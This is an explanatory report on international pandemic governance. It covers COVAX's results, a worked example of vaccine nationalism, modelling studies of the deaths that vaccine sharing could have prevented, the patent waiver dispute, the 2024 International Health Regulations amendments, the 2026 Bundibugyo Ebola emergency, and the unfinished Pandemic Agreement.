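The shortage ended in 2022, and COVAX soon had more doses than countries wanted. Coverage in low-income countries still lagged, now because of weak demand, distrust of the vaccines, and too little money and staff to deliver them. RTI International found that money for delivery had already been lacking when the first doses arrived in 2021. By the time COVAX closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered almost two billion doses to 146 countries, according to Itad, a consultancy that evaluated it. These made up 74 per cent of all doses in low-income countries and almost 13 per cent worldwide. COVAX had been short of money in early 2021, when more money could still have bought doses. Down To Earth's *COVID vaccines pillar COVAX to wind down by year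 end* put Gavi's unspent grants in 2023 at 2.7 billion dollars, most of which Gavi had freed by renegotiating its contracts.

COVAX had almost universal membership but no authority over its members. It competed with other buyers for vaccines and entered the market late. RTI International concludes that any future scheme must be able to work while rich countries meet their needs through other channels.

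### Why each country buys for itself

An example shows why two governments may compete for vaccines even when both would do better by sharing. Two countries each have 10 million people, including 2 million who are vulnerable because they are old or ill. Without a vaccine, the epidemic would kill 10,000 of every million vulnerable people and 500 of every million others, or 24,000 people in each country. One factory can make enough perfectly effective vaccine for 4 million people.

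If the countries pool their orders, each gets enough vaccine for its 2 million vulnerable people, and 4,000 of its other people die. If only one buys for itself, it gets the whole supply, vaccinates 2 million healthier people as well, and has 3,000 deaths, while the other country has 24,000. If both buy for themselves, each has an even chance of getting the whole supply and averages 13,500 deaths.

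| | B pools | B buys for itself |
|---|---|---|
| A pools | A loses 4,000, B loses 4,000 | A loses 24,000, B loses 3,000 |
| A buys for itself | A loses 3,000, B loses 24,000 | each loses 13,500 on average |

Whatever B does, A loses fewer people by buying for itself, and the same is true of B. So both buy for themselves, and together they lose 27,000 people instead of the 8,000 they would lose by sharing. Greed plays only a small part. If one country shares, the other saves only 1,000 more lives by taking everything than by sharing too. But a country that shares alone loses 10,500 more people than if it had competed. A government that would happily share may therefore buy for itself because it does not trust the other to share.

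Spare factory capacity would make the competition less harmful. Suppose a second plant could quickly supply another 2 million people in whichever country lost out. Then 4,000 people would die there instead of 24,000. If there were enough capacity for all 20 million people, the governments would have no reason to compete.

A binding contract would also change the result, because the governments would then be choosing between both pooling and both competing, and both would sign. But the contract has to bind whoever can stop the shipment. COVAX had legally binding commitments for up to 4.5 billion doses by September 2021, but these bound manufacturers, so the Indian government could still keep the Serum Institute's vaccine in India. The Pandemic Agreement will face the same difficulty, because it would have manufacturers promise the WHO a share of their production.

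Governments have a reason to sign such a contract early, while they do not know which vaccine will work. If two countries have each ordered a different vaccine and only one will succeed, each country can expect 13,500 deaths on its own, or 4,000 if they agree to share the successful one. They have to agree before the trial results are in, because afterwards the country with the successful vaccine would rather keep its doses. A rich country can also order both vaccines and no longer need a partner. Rich countries did roughly that in 2020, which is why the insurance argument appealed least to them, even though COVAX especially needed their money.

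The example makes pooling look better by giving both countries an even chance of winning the race. A country that is sure to win loses 3,000 people by competing and 4,000 by sharing, so it has no selfish reason to pool unless infections abroad end up harming it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How enlightened self-interest guided global vaccine sharing benefits all*, used a model of vaccines and travel to argue that such harm can make sharing serve a country's self-interest. In the example, even a country sure to win would lose fewer people by sharing if that prevented a new variant from killing more than 1,000 of its people.

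### How many deaths fairer sharing would have prevented

Watson and colleagues fitted a model of the epidemic to deaths in 185 countries and territories, excluding China. Because many countries register deaths poorly, the main version used excess deaths (deaths above the number normally expected) and filled gaps with estimates by *The Economist*. They inferred from the deaths how fast the virus was spreading at each point, then simulated the same epidemic without vaccines. They estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in the first year of vaccination.

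They then simulated faster vaccination in every country that had fallen short of a target. If each donor-funded country had fully vaccinated 20 per cent of its eligible population, as COVAX intended, about 156,900 more people would have survived. Meeting the WHO's goal of 40 per cent in every country would have saved about 599,300. In low-income countries, meeting the COVAX target would have prevented about 82,000 more deaths, a 45 per cent increase in the number prevented. Those countries had suffered roughly 1.1 million excess deaths since the pandemic began.

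This model adds doses in poor countries without taking any from rich ones, so it estimates the harm from missing the targets but is little help in estimating the harm from hoarding. It also assumes that people would have behaved the same way without vaccines and would have accepted the extra doses. Gavi and the WHO helped to fund the work, though the funders had no role in it.

Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022) addressed vaccine nationalism more directly in *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing*. They modelled 152 countries, keeping the world's vaccine supply as it was and changing only who got it. In their most generous scenario, governments pooled all doses from the start of 2021 and divided them in proportion to the number of people still unvaccinated. By the end of the year this would have prevented 1.3 million deaths, or about 13 per cent of the total.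 Deaths would have fallen by 39 per cent in low-income countries and by about a quarter in lower-middle-income ones.

Sharing vaccines by need would have raised deaths in high-income countries by 22 per cent and infections by about 43 per cent, unless those countries had kept their restrictions for longer. Moore and colleagues conclude that distribution by need "can have beneficial effects for all", based partly on a second set of results in which the sharing countries relax their restrictions more slowly and the worldwide death rate falls from 133 to 84 per 100,000 people. Much of that gain comes from an assumption that more infectious variants appear only once a certain number of people have been infected, so slower spread keeps the Delta variant from arising at all. But the earliest known samples of Delta, from India, date from October 2020, before any pooling could have begun, so sharing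 could not have prevented the variant, though it might have slowed its spread. The first result, in which deaths and infections rise in rich countries, therefore seems safer to rely on.

That estimate has weaknesses too. The model gives every country a vaccine like AstraZeneca's and assumes that 90 per cent of people over 60 would accept it. Many health systems could not have delivered doses that fast in early 2021. On the other hand, the scenario adds no production to the existing supply. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities*, a modelling study of 20 poorer countries, suggests that they would have avoided more than half of their deaths in the first months of the rollout if they had vaccinated at the rates of rich countries. If they had received the same number of doses as they actually did, but earlier, they would have avoided between 6 and 50 per cent. The wide range suggests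 that the benefit of earlier doses depended heavily on when each country's next wave came.

### The case for serving one's own citizens first

If pooling vaccines would have led to more deaths in rich countries, their governments had a serious reason to refuse it. A government answers to its own citizens, who pay its taxes and in 2020 were living under its lockdowns. Most people accept that a government may do more for its citizens than for foreigners, as parents may for their children. India's export halt is the hardest case for critics of vaccine nationalism. India was poor and in the middle of a catastrophe, and Watson and colleagues estimate that early in 2021 vaccines prevented more deaths in lower-middle-income countries than in any other income group, because of the Indian wave.

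The usual reply is that governments may give their own citizens some priority, but only up to a point. A government can much more easily justify vaccinating its own elderly before the elderly abroad than vaccinating its healthy students before nurses or the elderly abroad. The Conversation's *Covax misses its 2021 delivery target* pointed out in September 2021 that some rich countries were giving boosters and vaccinating children before many poor countries had given their adults a first dose. A middle position would let a government keep its doses until it has protected its most vulnerable people, or until deaths at home have fallen to the level of a bad influenza season, and would then require it to share. Moore and colleagues tested a similar policy, in which countries began sharing once they had offered two doses to everyone over 65. The benefits were still among the largest in the study.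 Waiting until everyone over 40 had been offered two doses lost most of these benefits, because many poorer countries had already had their wave by then.

Defenders of national priority also argue that there were vaccines to share because rich countries had funded them. The US programme Operation Warp Speed spent more than 10 billion dollars, much of it on production before trial results were available. Taxpayers might not have accepted that risk without a promise of early doses. This argument is stronger than its critics usually allow, because the world's supply might have been smaller under pooling, and dividing fewer doses more fairly could have saved fewer lives.

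Moore and colleagues suspect that sharing could instead have strengthened the incentive to expand production. The countries that financed and produced the vaccines already had plenty, so they had little reason to make more. One pandemic does not provide enough evidence to settle this. Poorer countries also contributed to the vaccines, for example through trial volunteers in South Africa, Brazil and Argentina. And paying for a factory can justify receiving doses first without justifying an order for several times a country's population. COVAX was designed to take the same early financial risk for everyone, but it did not have the money in 2020.

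### The dispute over patents

Many poorer countries wanted to make vaccines themselves instead of waiting for others to share them. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules require members to protect trade secrets and to protect patents for 20 years. On 2 October 2020, before any vaccine trial had reported final results, India and South Africa proposed suspending these requirements for all COVID-19 vaccines, tests and treatments until most of the world's population was immune. More than 100 countries eventually supported the idea. But the WTO decides by consensus, and the European Union, Britain, Switzerland and the United States opposed the proposal.

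Supporters of a patent waiver argued that a few companies were deciding how much the world could produce, although governments had paid for much of the research. Opponents replied that patents were not what limited production, because a vaccine factory needs trained staff, scarce materials and detailed knowledge of the process, and suspending a patent supplies none of these. They also feared that a waiver would lead companies to invest less in the next pandemic. In May 2021 the United States changed sides and supported a waiver for vaccines only. The EU instead proposed making compulsory licences easier to use. Governments can already use these licences to let others produce a patented product without the owner's consent.

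The evidence supports the waiver's opponents in the short term. A waiver in October 2020 would probably have added few doses in 2021, when they were scarcest. Moderna announced that month that it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, yet no other company brought a copy of its vaccine to market in 2021. In early 2022 the South African company Afrigen, working with a WHO programme, made a laboratory-scale copy without Moderna's help. Copying was therefore possible but slow, and would have been faster if Moderna had shared its methods. A waiver might have mattered more in a longer pandemic, particularly if governments had also required companies to hand over their know-how. Watson and colleagues also call for faster sharing of both intellectual property and technology.

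On 17 June 2022, WTO ministers decided that for five years developing countries could authorize the production of COVID-19 vaccines without the patent holder's consent and export any amount of the output. The ordinary rules reserve most production under a compulsory licence for the domestic market. The decision leaves trade secrets protected and does not cover tests or treatments. Ministers gave themselves six months to consider adding tests and treatments, but members had still not agreed by February 2024. The decision came too late to relieve the vaccine shortage, because by mid-2022 Gavi was trying to get out of contracts for unwanted doses.

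## Amending the International Health Regulations

In May 2022, the World Health Assembly amended the International Health Regulations for the first time since the pandemic began. Two years later it adopted a much larger set of amendments. Amending the regulations looked easier than writing a treaty, because amendments take effect without ratification.

### From the American proposals to the 2024 text

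At first neither the member states nor the Secretariat wanted to reopen the regulations, because nobody could predict what a renegotiation would produce. The United States, which opposed the idea of a new pandemic treaty that had gained support in 2021, pushed for it anyway by submitting a broad package of amendments to the existing rules in January 2022. The package would have allowed the WHO to act on unofficial reports without first consulting the government concerned, allowed the Director-General to issue an intermediate alert for events short of an emergency, and created a committee to monitor compliance. Much of this resembled what the reviewers of the COVID-19 response had asked for a year earlier.

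In May 2022, the Assembly could agree only to change the timetable for future amendments. Under the new timetable, an amendment takes effect 12 months after the Director-General notifies governments of its adoption, instead of 24, and governments have 10 months to reject it or enter a reservation, instead of 18. The Assembly also invited proposals on the whole text, and governments submitted more than 300.

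The United States and the European Union wanted a body that could press governments to comply. Many developing countries, which had just waited a year for vaccines, wanted guaranteed access to medical products, technology and money. Stricter reporting and inspection would mainly burden countries where outbreaks begin, while a duty to share vaccines would mainly burden countries that make them. Each side could have accepted the other's demands in exchange for its own, but each got a much weaker version of what it wanted.

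The Assembly adopted the amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024, one day after the shorter timetable came into force. Tedros notified governments on 19 September 2024, and they had until 19 July 2025 to object. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, more than five and a half years after he declared COVID-19 an emergency.

### Alarm and information

The best-known amendment gives the Director-General a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency. It must first be a public health emergency of international concern, and a communicable disease must be the cause. Four further conditions apply:

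- The disease has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and better coordinated international action that involves the whole of government and society.

The Director-General declares a pandemic emergency by the same procedure as an ordinary emergency. Had the category existed in 2020, Tedros could probably have declared a pandemic emergency weeks before he called COVID-19 a pandemic, because a high risk of wide spread is enough. But under the regulations, the WHO has hardly any more powers in a pandemic emergency than in an ordinary one. The planned treaty would attach further duties to a pandemic emergency.

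Government negotiators considered adding a lower level of alert, an "early action alert", for events that called for WHO recommendations but did not yet amount to an emergency, but they rejected it. If a future emergency committee is as evenly split as the one of January 2020, the Director-General will again have no option between declaring an emergency and not declaring one.

The amendments slightly strengthened the WHO's role in sharing information. Under the 2005 rules, if a government declined the WHO's help in assessing a dangerous event, the WHO "may" tell other states what it knew. It now "should" do so, taking the government's views into account. This gives a Director-General more grounds for speaking up and makes silence harder to justify. But the WHO must still ask the government to verify an unofficial report before acting on it. It generally does not pass governments' reports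 on to other states until it has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread or found another reason listed in the rules. It may release such information to the public only if other information about the event is already public. The Independent Panel had asked for the WHO to have powers of immediate publication and access at short notice, but governments granted neither.

Each state must also name a National IHR Authority to coordinate how its ministries and agencies carry out the regulations. Since 2005 every state had needed a focal point for exchanging messages with the WHO, but that office often had little influence over the rest of the government. The WHO Secretariat asked governments, in a letter titled *nomination of technical focal points*, to explain to the relevant domestic bodies how the focal point and the new authority would divide the work. The authority answers to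 its own government, so any power it gains comes from other parts of that government.

### Access to vaccines, and money

Developing countries obtained a reference to equity and solidarity among the principles of the regulations, and a longer Article 13 on medical products. During an emergency, the WHO must "facilitate, and work to remove barriers to" fair and timely access to these products. The Director-General must assess what countries need and whether they can get and afford it, then publish the assessment and keep it up to date. He must use existing schemes for sharing products or help to set up new ones, and support countries that want to produce more themselves. If a country asks for the technical file on a product, he must share it within 30 days, as long as the manufacturer agrees.

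Most of these duties fall on the WHO. Governments promise to help "subject to applicable law and available resources", for instance by encouraging companies to make access fairer and disclosing relevant terms of their research contracts. In *New Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, Munoz Tellez (2025) describes the WHO as having a "facilitator's role". She works for the South Centre, an organization of developing countries, and defends the amendments, but says they give the WHO no new powers. Some critics add that Article 13 mostly describes what the Secretariat was already doing.

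The article gives the WHO a formal mandate to coordinate a successor to COVAX, which was improvised in 2020. It also obliges the Director-General to consider whether countries can obtain a product before issuing advice that depends on it, such as asking travellers for proof of vaccination. But it gives the WHO no more power over governments that stop deliveries, as India and Italy did in 2021, than COVAX had.

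Developing countries had asked for a new fund to help them meet the requirements of the regulations. The amendments instead created a Coordinating Financial Mechanism under Article 44 bis. The World Health Assembly supervises the mechanism, which is to study what countries lack, list available sources of finance, help governments apply to them, and try to attract voluntary contributions. No government has to pay into it, and a separate promise to maintain or increase domestic spending depends on available resources. The amendments also added prevention and access to health services to the capacities that every state must build, so poorer countries took on more duties without any assured money to meet them.

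### Compliance and border closures

Article 54 bis creates a States Parties Committee for the Implementation of the International Health Regulations, which is open to all parties and must meet at least every two years. A subcommittee gives it technical advice. Governments previously had no dedicated body for discussing how well the regulations were being carried out, and the Assembly dealt with them for only a few hours once a year.

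The United States and the European Union wanted a committee that would examine whether states complied. The African countries proposed a more political forum, and their model largely prevailed. Under the final wording, the committee is "facilitative and consultative in nature only" and must work in a "non-adversarial, non-punitive" manner. It cannot investigate governments or rule that they have broken the regulations. Its meetings could still embarrass a government that has neglected its duties, and regular peer pressure sometimes works in other fields. But the committee can do little to a government determined to withhold information, as China did after 2020.

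Governments also kept their freedom to depart from WHO advice. Several proposals would have narrowed Article 43, which covers states' own border and trade restrictions, but governments adopted only one small change. A country harmed by such a restriction could already ask the state that imposed it for talks, and the Director-General may now help to arrange them. The talks are confidential unless both sides agree otherwise. Fear of these restrictions therefore remains a reason for governments to delay reporting an outbreak.

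The British case suggests how much a well-organized state had to change to comply with the amendments. In *International Health Regulations amendments*, Dalton (2025), a junior health minister, told Parliament that the United Kingdom already complied in all but three areas. It had to name its Health Security Agency as the national authority, include the pandemic emergency in its planning, and send representatives to the new committee and, if required, its subcommittee.

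### Eleven rejections

Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments. Seven said their constitutions required parliament to approve new international obligations first. The World Health Assembly had shortened the deadline for objections in 2022 to speed up reform, which left these parliaments too little time. Late objections have no legal effect, so a government still waiting for its parliament in July 2025 had to reject the amendments to avoid being bound. The other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, seem to have acted for political reasons, mostly the belief that the regulations interfere with national sovereignty.

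Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia had rejected the 2022 change, so they kept the longer deadlines, and the 2024 amendments were not due to take effect for them until a year later. The Netherlands rejected both the 2022 change and the 2024 amendments.

| States | Position on the 2024 amendments | Rules in force for them on 19 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Brazil, Canada, Czech Republic, Germany, Netherlands, Philippines | Rejected, pending approval by parliament | Regulations without the 2024 amendments |
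| Argentina, Israel, Italy, United States | Rejected, apparently over sovereignty | Regulations without the 2024 amendments |
| Iran, New Zealand, Slovakia | Still within the longer deadlines | Regulations without the 2024 amendments, which were due on 19 September 2026 |
| All other parties, about 180 | Accepted, usually by not objecting | Amended regulations |

Five of the eleven belong to the European Union. In May 2025, *Council Decision (EU) 2025/1129* had invited all member states to accept the amendments without reservations, as far as they concerned matters already covered by EU rules. Only states can be parties to the regulations, so the EU had to work through its members.

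The eleven remain bound by the older regulations, including the duty to report outbreaks. They do not have to recognize the new "pandemic emergency" level, but any pandemic emergency the Director-General declares is by definition also an ordinary emergency, which they do recognize. These differences therefore matter less for reporting and emergency declarations than for Article 13, which contains mild promises to help other countries obtain medical products. The United States and Germany, where companies developed the leading mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, did not take on those promises. It is also unclear whether states that rejected the amendments may sit on the new committee, which is open to "all States Parties" but exists only under the amended text.

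A state can withdraw its rejection at any time by notifying the Director-General, and the amendments apply to it as soon as he receives the notice. The seven states with constitutional objections are expected to do this once their parliaments have agreed. The WHO's consolidated text of September 2025 records which version applied to each state on the day the amendments took effect, so determining a country's current duties also requires checking for later notices.

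Italy seems unlikely to change its position soon. According to *Italy says the WHO is overstepping its mandate*, by Interest of Justice, an Italian representative told a UN meeting on 25 September 2026 that the country did not support the amendments. Interest of Justice campaigns against the WHO and has sued to invalidate the amendments, but it attributes its account of Italy's reasons to the news service Health Policy Watch.

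### Could the WHO order a lockdown?

The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. HHS's announcement, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), claims that the amendments would let the WHO "order global lockdowns, travel restrictions, or any other measures it sees fit" in response to vague "potential public health risks".

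The text does not support this. The WHO can respond to an emergency only with recommendations, which Article 1 defines as "non-binding advice". Article 3 confirms that states have the sovereign right to make and carry out their own health laws, and Article 43 lets them depart from the advice. The WHO has no police and cannot impose fines or sanctions to enforce a lockdown. The phrase about potential risks does appear in Article 19, but that passage requires governments to provide data on sources of infection at ports and airports, on request and "as far as practicable".

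Tedros had answered the same accusation in a speech in Dubai in February 2024, before the Assembly adopted the amendments. He said that the WHO had imposed no lockdowns or mandates during COVID-19, had no power to do so and was not seeking any. Dalton gave the British Parliament the same reading of the final text four days before the American announcement. She also said that nobody had ever proposed giving the WHO power over decisions such as lockdowns. That claim is too strong. One 2022 proposal would have deleted the word "non-binding" from the definition of recommendations, and under another, states would have undertaken to follow the WHO's recommendations in their international response to an emergency. Negotiators dropped both. People who read the early drafts had some reason for alarm, but HHS made its claim more than a year after the final text was public.

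Some of the American complaints are weaker than others. Health Secretary Kennedy warned of "narrative management, propaganda, and censorship". The amended regulations do require states to build the capacity to address misinformation and disinformation as part of informing the public about risks. Each government decides how to do that, and the WHO cannot order it to remove content, but a government that wanted to silence critics could cite the provision. HHS also called the process rushed. That is hard to reconcile with more than two years of negotiations that the United States had started, although delegates were still settling the wording during the Assembly that adopted the amendments.

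A milder worry about sovereignty is that WHO advice carries political weight, so a minister who ignores it during a "pandemic emergency" may find that harder to defend than before. Most governments disregarded the WHO's travel advice in early 2020, which suggests that this pressure is modest. The change of administration in Washington probably explains the US rejection of the amendments better than anything in their text. The Biden administration proposed stronger powers for the WHO in 2022 and joined the consensus on a weaker version in 2024. The Trump administration then rejected that version.

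### Ebola in 2026

The amended regulations were seriously tested within eight months. On 17 May 2026, Tedros declared an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda a public health emergency of international concern. The cause was the Bundibugyo virus, a rare type of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment. According to 444's *Ritka vírustörzs okoz Ebola-járványt Kelet-Afrikában, nincs ellene oltás* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the WHO acted because the disease had crossed a border and nobody knew how large the outbreak was. Tedros thought there could be many more cases than the official count.

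At the time, the Congolese province of Ituri had 8 confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, according to Darik News' *80 жертви и растящ брой случаи*, a Bulgarian report. Laboratories had also confirmed one case in Kinshasa and two apparently unlinked cases in the Ugandan capital, Kampala. So many suspected deaths with so few confirmed cases suggest that the virus had been spreading for some time before anyone identified it.

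Tedros declared the emergency two days after the Congolese health ministry announced the 80 deaths, far faster than his predecessor acted in 2014. The amendments explain little of the difference, since both Directors-General had the same power to declare an emergency. The memory of 2014 and the cases in two capital cities probably mattered more.

The WHO said from the start that the outbreak did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency. It advised people with the disease and their contacts not to travel abroad, except for medical evacuation. It also urged governments not to close borders or restrict trade, because travellers would then cross at places without health checks.

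On 5 June the WHO and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, the African Union's health agency, launched a joint response plan and asked for 518 million dollars. By the next day, WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) recorded 515 confirmed cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 19 in Uganda, some of them health workers. Uganda detected no new cases after 16 July, and the experts advising Tedros praised its government for controlling the disease quickly, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). But they called the outbreak's continuing growth in the Democratic Republic of the Congo a "grave concern".

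By 26 August the WHO had counted 5,794 confirmed cases there, including 2,786 deaths. By 17 November the count had risen to 11,613 cases and 5,678 deaths, about half the death toll of the West African epidemic. Kenya and Nigeria had also reported cases, but they had no new ones and had begun the 42-day wait after which a country can declare its outbreak over. The WHO named rising insecurity as the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. Of 720 deaths in three weeks, 452 occurred outside treatment centres, which means many patients never reached care or reached it too late. A quick declaration evidently could not make up for armed conflict, late detection and the lack of a vaccine.

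On 18 November Tedros followed the committee's advice and kept the emergency in force. The epidemic had by then lasted six months, but almost all its cases were in one country. A pandemic emergency requires that a disease has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so. The new level of alarm therefore did not apply to the first major emergency after its creation.

The outbreak also tested the WHO's duty to publish assessments of medical supplies. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), in *WHO*, an article for the advocacy group Third World Network, complained at the end of August that the Secretariat had published nothing on the availability of the products needed against Ebola. Third World Network has long campaigned for stronger rights to such products, and with no approved vaccine or drug there was less to assess than in 2021. But the duty also covers tests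 and protective equipment, and it is one of the few in Article 13 that the WHO can fulfil without help from governments. If the complaint is right, the Secretariat neglected a central part of the new article when it first had the chance to apply it.

The States Parties Committee would be an obvious place to raise this. The Assembly wanted it to meet by September 2026, and WHO's letter to governments, *first meeting of the state parties committee*, scheduled the meeting for 31 August to 2 September, for two and a half hours a day. The agenda was mostly procedural. The committee was to adopt by consensus the terms of reference for itself, its subcommittee and the financial mechanism. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) had prepared a common EU position on these terms in July.

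Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar criticized the drafts on the day the meeting was due to open. The list of the committee's tasks covered what governments must do but left out any review of the WHO's own work, including its duties on access to medical products. Governments had created the committee to oversee the regulations, but the Secretariat would help its chair and vice-chair choose the members of its technical advisory subcommittee from lists of WHO experts. Other governments would have almost no say in the selection.

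## The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

While governments were amending the International Health Regulations, they were also negotiating a treaty. Developing countries got only weak promises about vaccines in the regulations and hoped the treaty would give them a firmer claim. The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but at the end of 2026 no state could yet sign it. Governments still had to agree on an annex about pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), the system under which countries would share dangerous pathogens and receive some of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments.

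### From the first proposal to adoption

Charles Michel, who chaired the meetings of the European Union's heads of government, proposed a pandemic treaty in November 2020. On 30 March 2021, Michel, Tedros and more than 20 national leaders repeated the proposal in an article published in newspapers in many countries. They recalled how leaders had built the multilateral system after two world wars, and wanted a similar response to COVID-19. Their argument was a popular form of the idea that crises centralize international governance. The leaders of Britain, France, Germany, Indonesia and South Africa signed the article, but those of China, Russia and the United States did not.

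The Assembly took up the proposal at a special session that ended on 1 December 2021. A few days earlier, South Africa had reported the Omicron variant, and many governments had reacted by banning flights from southern Africa. According to a WHO report on the negotiations, the Assembly set up a negotiating body open to all member states and asked for a result by May 2024. The mandate left open whether the result would be binding, and in July 2022 the negotiators decided to aim for a binding treaty.

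Their first full draft, known as the zero draft, followed on 1 February 2023. It referred to a "catastrophic failure of the international community in showing solidarity and equity" (WHO, 2023). Rigby and Tétrault-Farber (2023) reported in *Draft WHO pandemic deal pushes for equity to avoid COVID 'failure' repeat* that the draft would reserve 20 per cent of tests, vaccines and treatments for poorer countries and called for waiving intellectual property rights during pandemics. Governments argued about both ideas for the next two years.

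By May 2024 the negotiators had no agreed text, and the Assembly gave them up to another year. A WHO draft from September 2024 marks text with initial agreement in green and text close to agreement in yellow, and puts disputed words in brackets. The negotiators worked on the principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". This let governments trade concessions across subjects, but a dispute over one article could hold up all the others.

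American negotiators left the talks after President Trump began withdrawing the United States from the WHO in January 2025, according to Firstpost's *A victory for public health*. Their departure probably made a deal easier to reach, because the United States had been among the countries resisting compulsory technology transfers. It also made the treaty less valuable, because it would not bind the country that had spent the most on COVID-19 vaccines.

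The rest of the text came together in April 2025. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) describes a final day on which negotiators worked for more than 24 hours without a break. They had already accepted that manufacturers would share a fixed percentage of their production, one of the main demands of developing countries. The last dispute was over technology transfer. Some governments insisted that it be strictly voluntary, while others wanted stronger obligations. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that negotiators resolved this by adding that any transfer must be "mutually agreed". They had now approved all 32 pages, but only because they had left the details of PABS for later.

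Slovakia, whose prime minister was sceptical of COVID-19 vaccines, insisted on a vote when the text reached an Assembly committee on 19 May 2025. The committee approved it by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025) lists the abstaining states as Bulgaria, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Italy, Jamaica, the Netherlands, Paraguay, Poland, Russia and Slovakia. Five of them belong to the European Union, which had started the process, and the then Dutch prime minister had signed the 2021 article.

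Third World Network reports that another 46 states were absent and that 83 votes would have been enough. Few of the absent states can have opposed the treaty, because 173 countries had signed up to speak in favour, according to Health Policy Watch's *Country after country endorses pandemic agreement in enormous show of support*. The full Assembly adopted the treaty by consensus the next day.

### What the treaty asks of governments

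"The World and Japan" Database (2025), an online collection of diplomatic documents, reproduces the treaty's text. Many of its duties apply only "as appropriate" or subject to national law and available resources.

Article 4, on prevention, goes further than the regulations, which mostly deal with outbreaks that have already begun. Each party must draw up plans to reduce the risk of diseases passing from animals to people, make laboratories safer, keep up routine vaccination and watch for new pathogens. The treaty's governing body may add non-binding guidelines. In a reversal of the usual roles, developed countries wanted a detailed annex on prevention and most developing countries refused, according to Third World Network's magazine, Third World Resurgence. The magazine points out that the articles on prevention give poorer countries no assurance of additional support. Global Policy Forum's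 *World Health Assembly 2025* (2025) criticizes the result for lacking mandatory measures against deforestation and intensive animal farming, which can expose people to new diseases.

Under Article 11, governments should promote the transfer of technology "as mutually agreed" to manufacturers in developing countries, for example through licences or conditions on public funding. A footnote defines the phrase as "willingly undertaken and on mutually agreed terms", so no government has to make a company reveal its methods. During a pandemic emergency, governments are to encourage patent holders to charge reasonable royalties or none. None of this would have obliged Moderna to help Afrigen, the South African company that copied its vaccine. Article 9 is somewhat firmer, because it requires each government to adopt policies on attaching conditions to the research it funds, so that poorer countries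 get timely access to the products. Each government chooses its own conditions, which may include licences for other manufacturers and affordable prices.

Article 13 creates a Global Supply Chain and Logistics Network to distribute supplies. The WHO is to develop and coordinate the network, which would estimate supply and demand, help countries buy products, and build up stockpiles that it could release quickly. It would be a permanent successor to COVAX, in place before the next pandemic. The treaty assigns each task to the organization best placed to perform it, so the WHO would not necessarily buy or ship the products itself.

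The provisions against vaccine nationalism are weak. Governments "should avoid" national stockpiles that unnecessarily exceed their needs, and they must "consider" setting aside part of their purchases for countries in difficulty. They also recognize the importance of keeping emergency trade restrictions targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary. Neither Canada's large advance orders nor India's export halt in 2021 would clearly have broken these rules.

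The treaty creates no fund that governments must pay into. Under Article 18, it uses the Coordinating Financial Mechanism of the amended regulations, which seeks funding but has none of its own to distribute. Parties promise to maintain or increase their domestic spending "as necessary".

A Conference of the Parties, in which each party has one vote, will govern the treaty and review it every five years. Parties must report to the conference on what they have done, and the Secretariat will publish the reports. At its second meeting, the conference is to set up a mechanism to improve implementation. The mechanism can make only non-binding recommendations and, like the new committee under the regulations, cannot punish governments. Disputes between two parties about what the treaty requires go to arbitration only if both consent in writing.

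The WHO Secretariat will also serve as the treaty's secretariat. Under Article 22, neither the Secretariat nor the Director-General has "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" national laws or policies, or to impose measures such as travel bans, vaccination mandates or lockdowns. The WHO had none of these powers before, but the clause addresses fears about sovereignty more explicitly than anything in the regulations.

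The zero draft had asked for more in several areas:

| Subject | Zero draft, February 2023 | Treaty, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Products for the WHO | 20 per cent of production | A target of 20 per cent from "participating" manufacturers, with the terms left to the annex |
| Intellectual property | Support for temporary waivers during pandemics | The right to use existing exceptions, and cooperation on temporary measures that governments have agreed elsewhere |
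| Domestic spending | At least 5 per cent of health spending on pandemics and the recovery of health systems | Maintain or increase "as necessary", within available resources |
| Checks on preparedness | Regular reviews by other countries | Each country monitors itself and reports to the conference |

The production share was weakened less than the rest, perhaps because it would fall on companies rather than directly on governments' budgets or laws. But the system for obtaining it became vaguer. The March 2024 draft (WHO, 2024) described a network of laboratories that would accept legally binding terms and tell users of samples what they owed in return, whereas the adopted treaty leaves such details to the annex.

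### The influenza model

PABS has a working predecessor, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which the Assembly adopted in 2011 after a dispute over bird flu. Indonesia had been freely sharing samples of the H5N1 influenza virus with the WHO's laboratories, but stopped around the end of 2006 after learning that a foreign company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. It expected to be unable to afford the vaccine or to have to wait behind richer countries for it. Other governments worried about losing track of a virus that might cause a pandemic. After four years of talks, governments agreed that countries would share their viruses and companies would give something in return.

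The framework uses two standard contracts, one for samples that move between laboratories in the WHO's influenza network and one between the WHO and outside companies that want the samples. Under the second, a vaccine maker chooses from a list of commitments, such as donating about a tenth of its vaccine production to the WHO in a pandemic, reserving a similar share at affordable prices, or licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the network also pay annual contributions, which are meant to add up to half of the network's running costs. A company that signs a contract is legally bound by it, although the framework itself is not a treaty, so no parliament had to ratify it.

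The influenza framework influenced the Pandemic Agreement. An overview by PAHO (2023), the WHO's regional office for the Americas, lists it among the sources of the zero draft, and the adopted text requires PABS to complement the framework without duplicating it.

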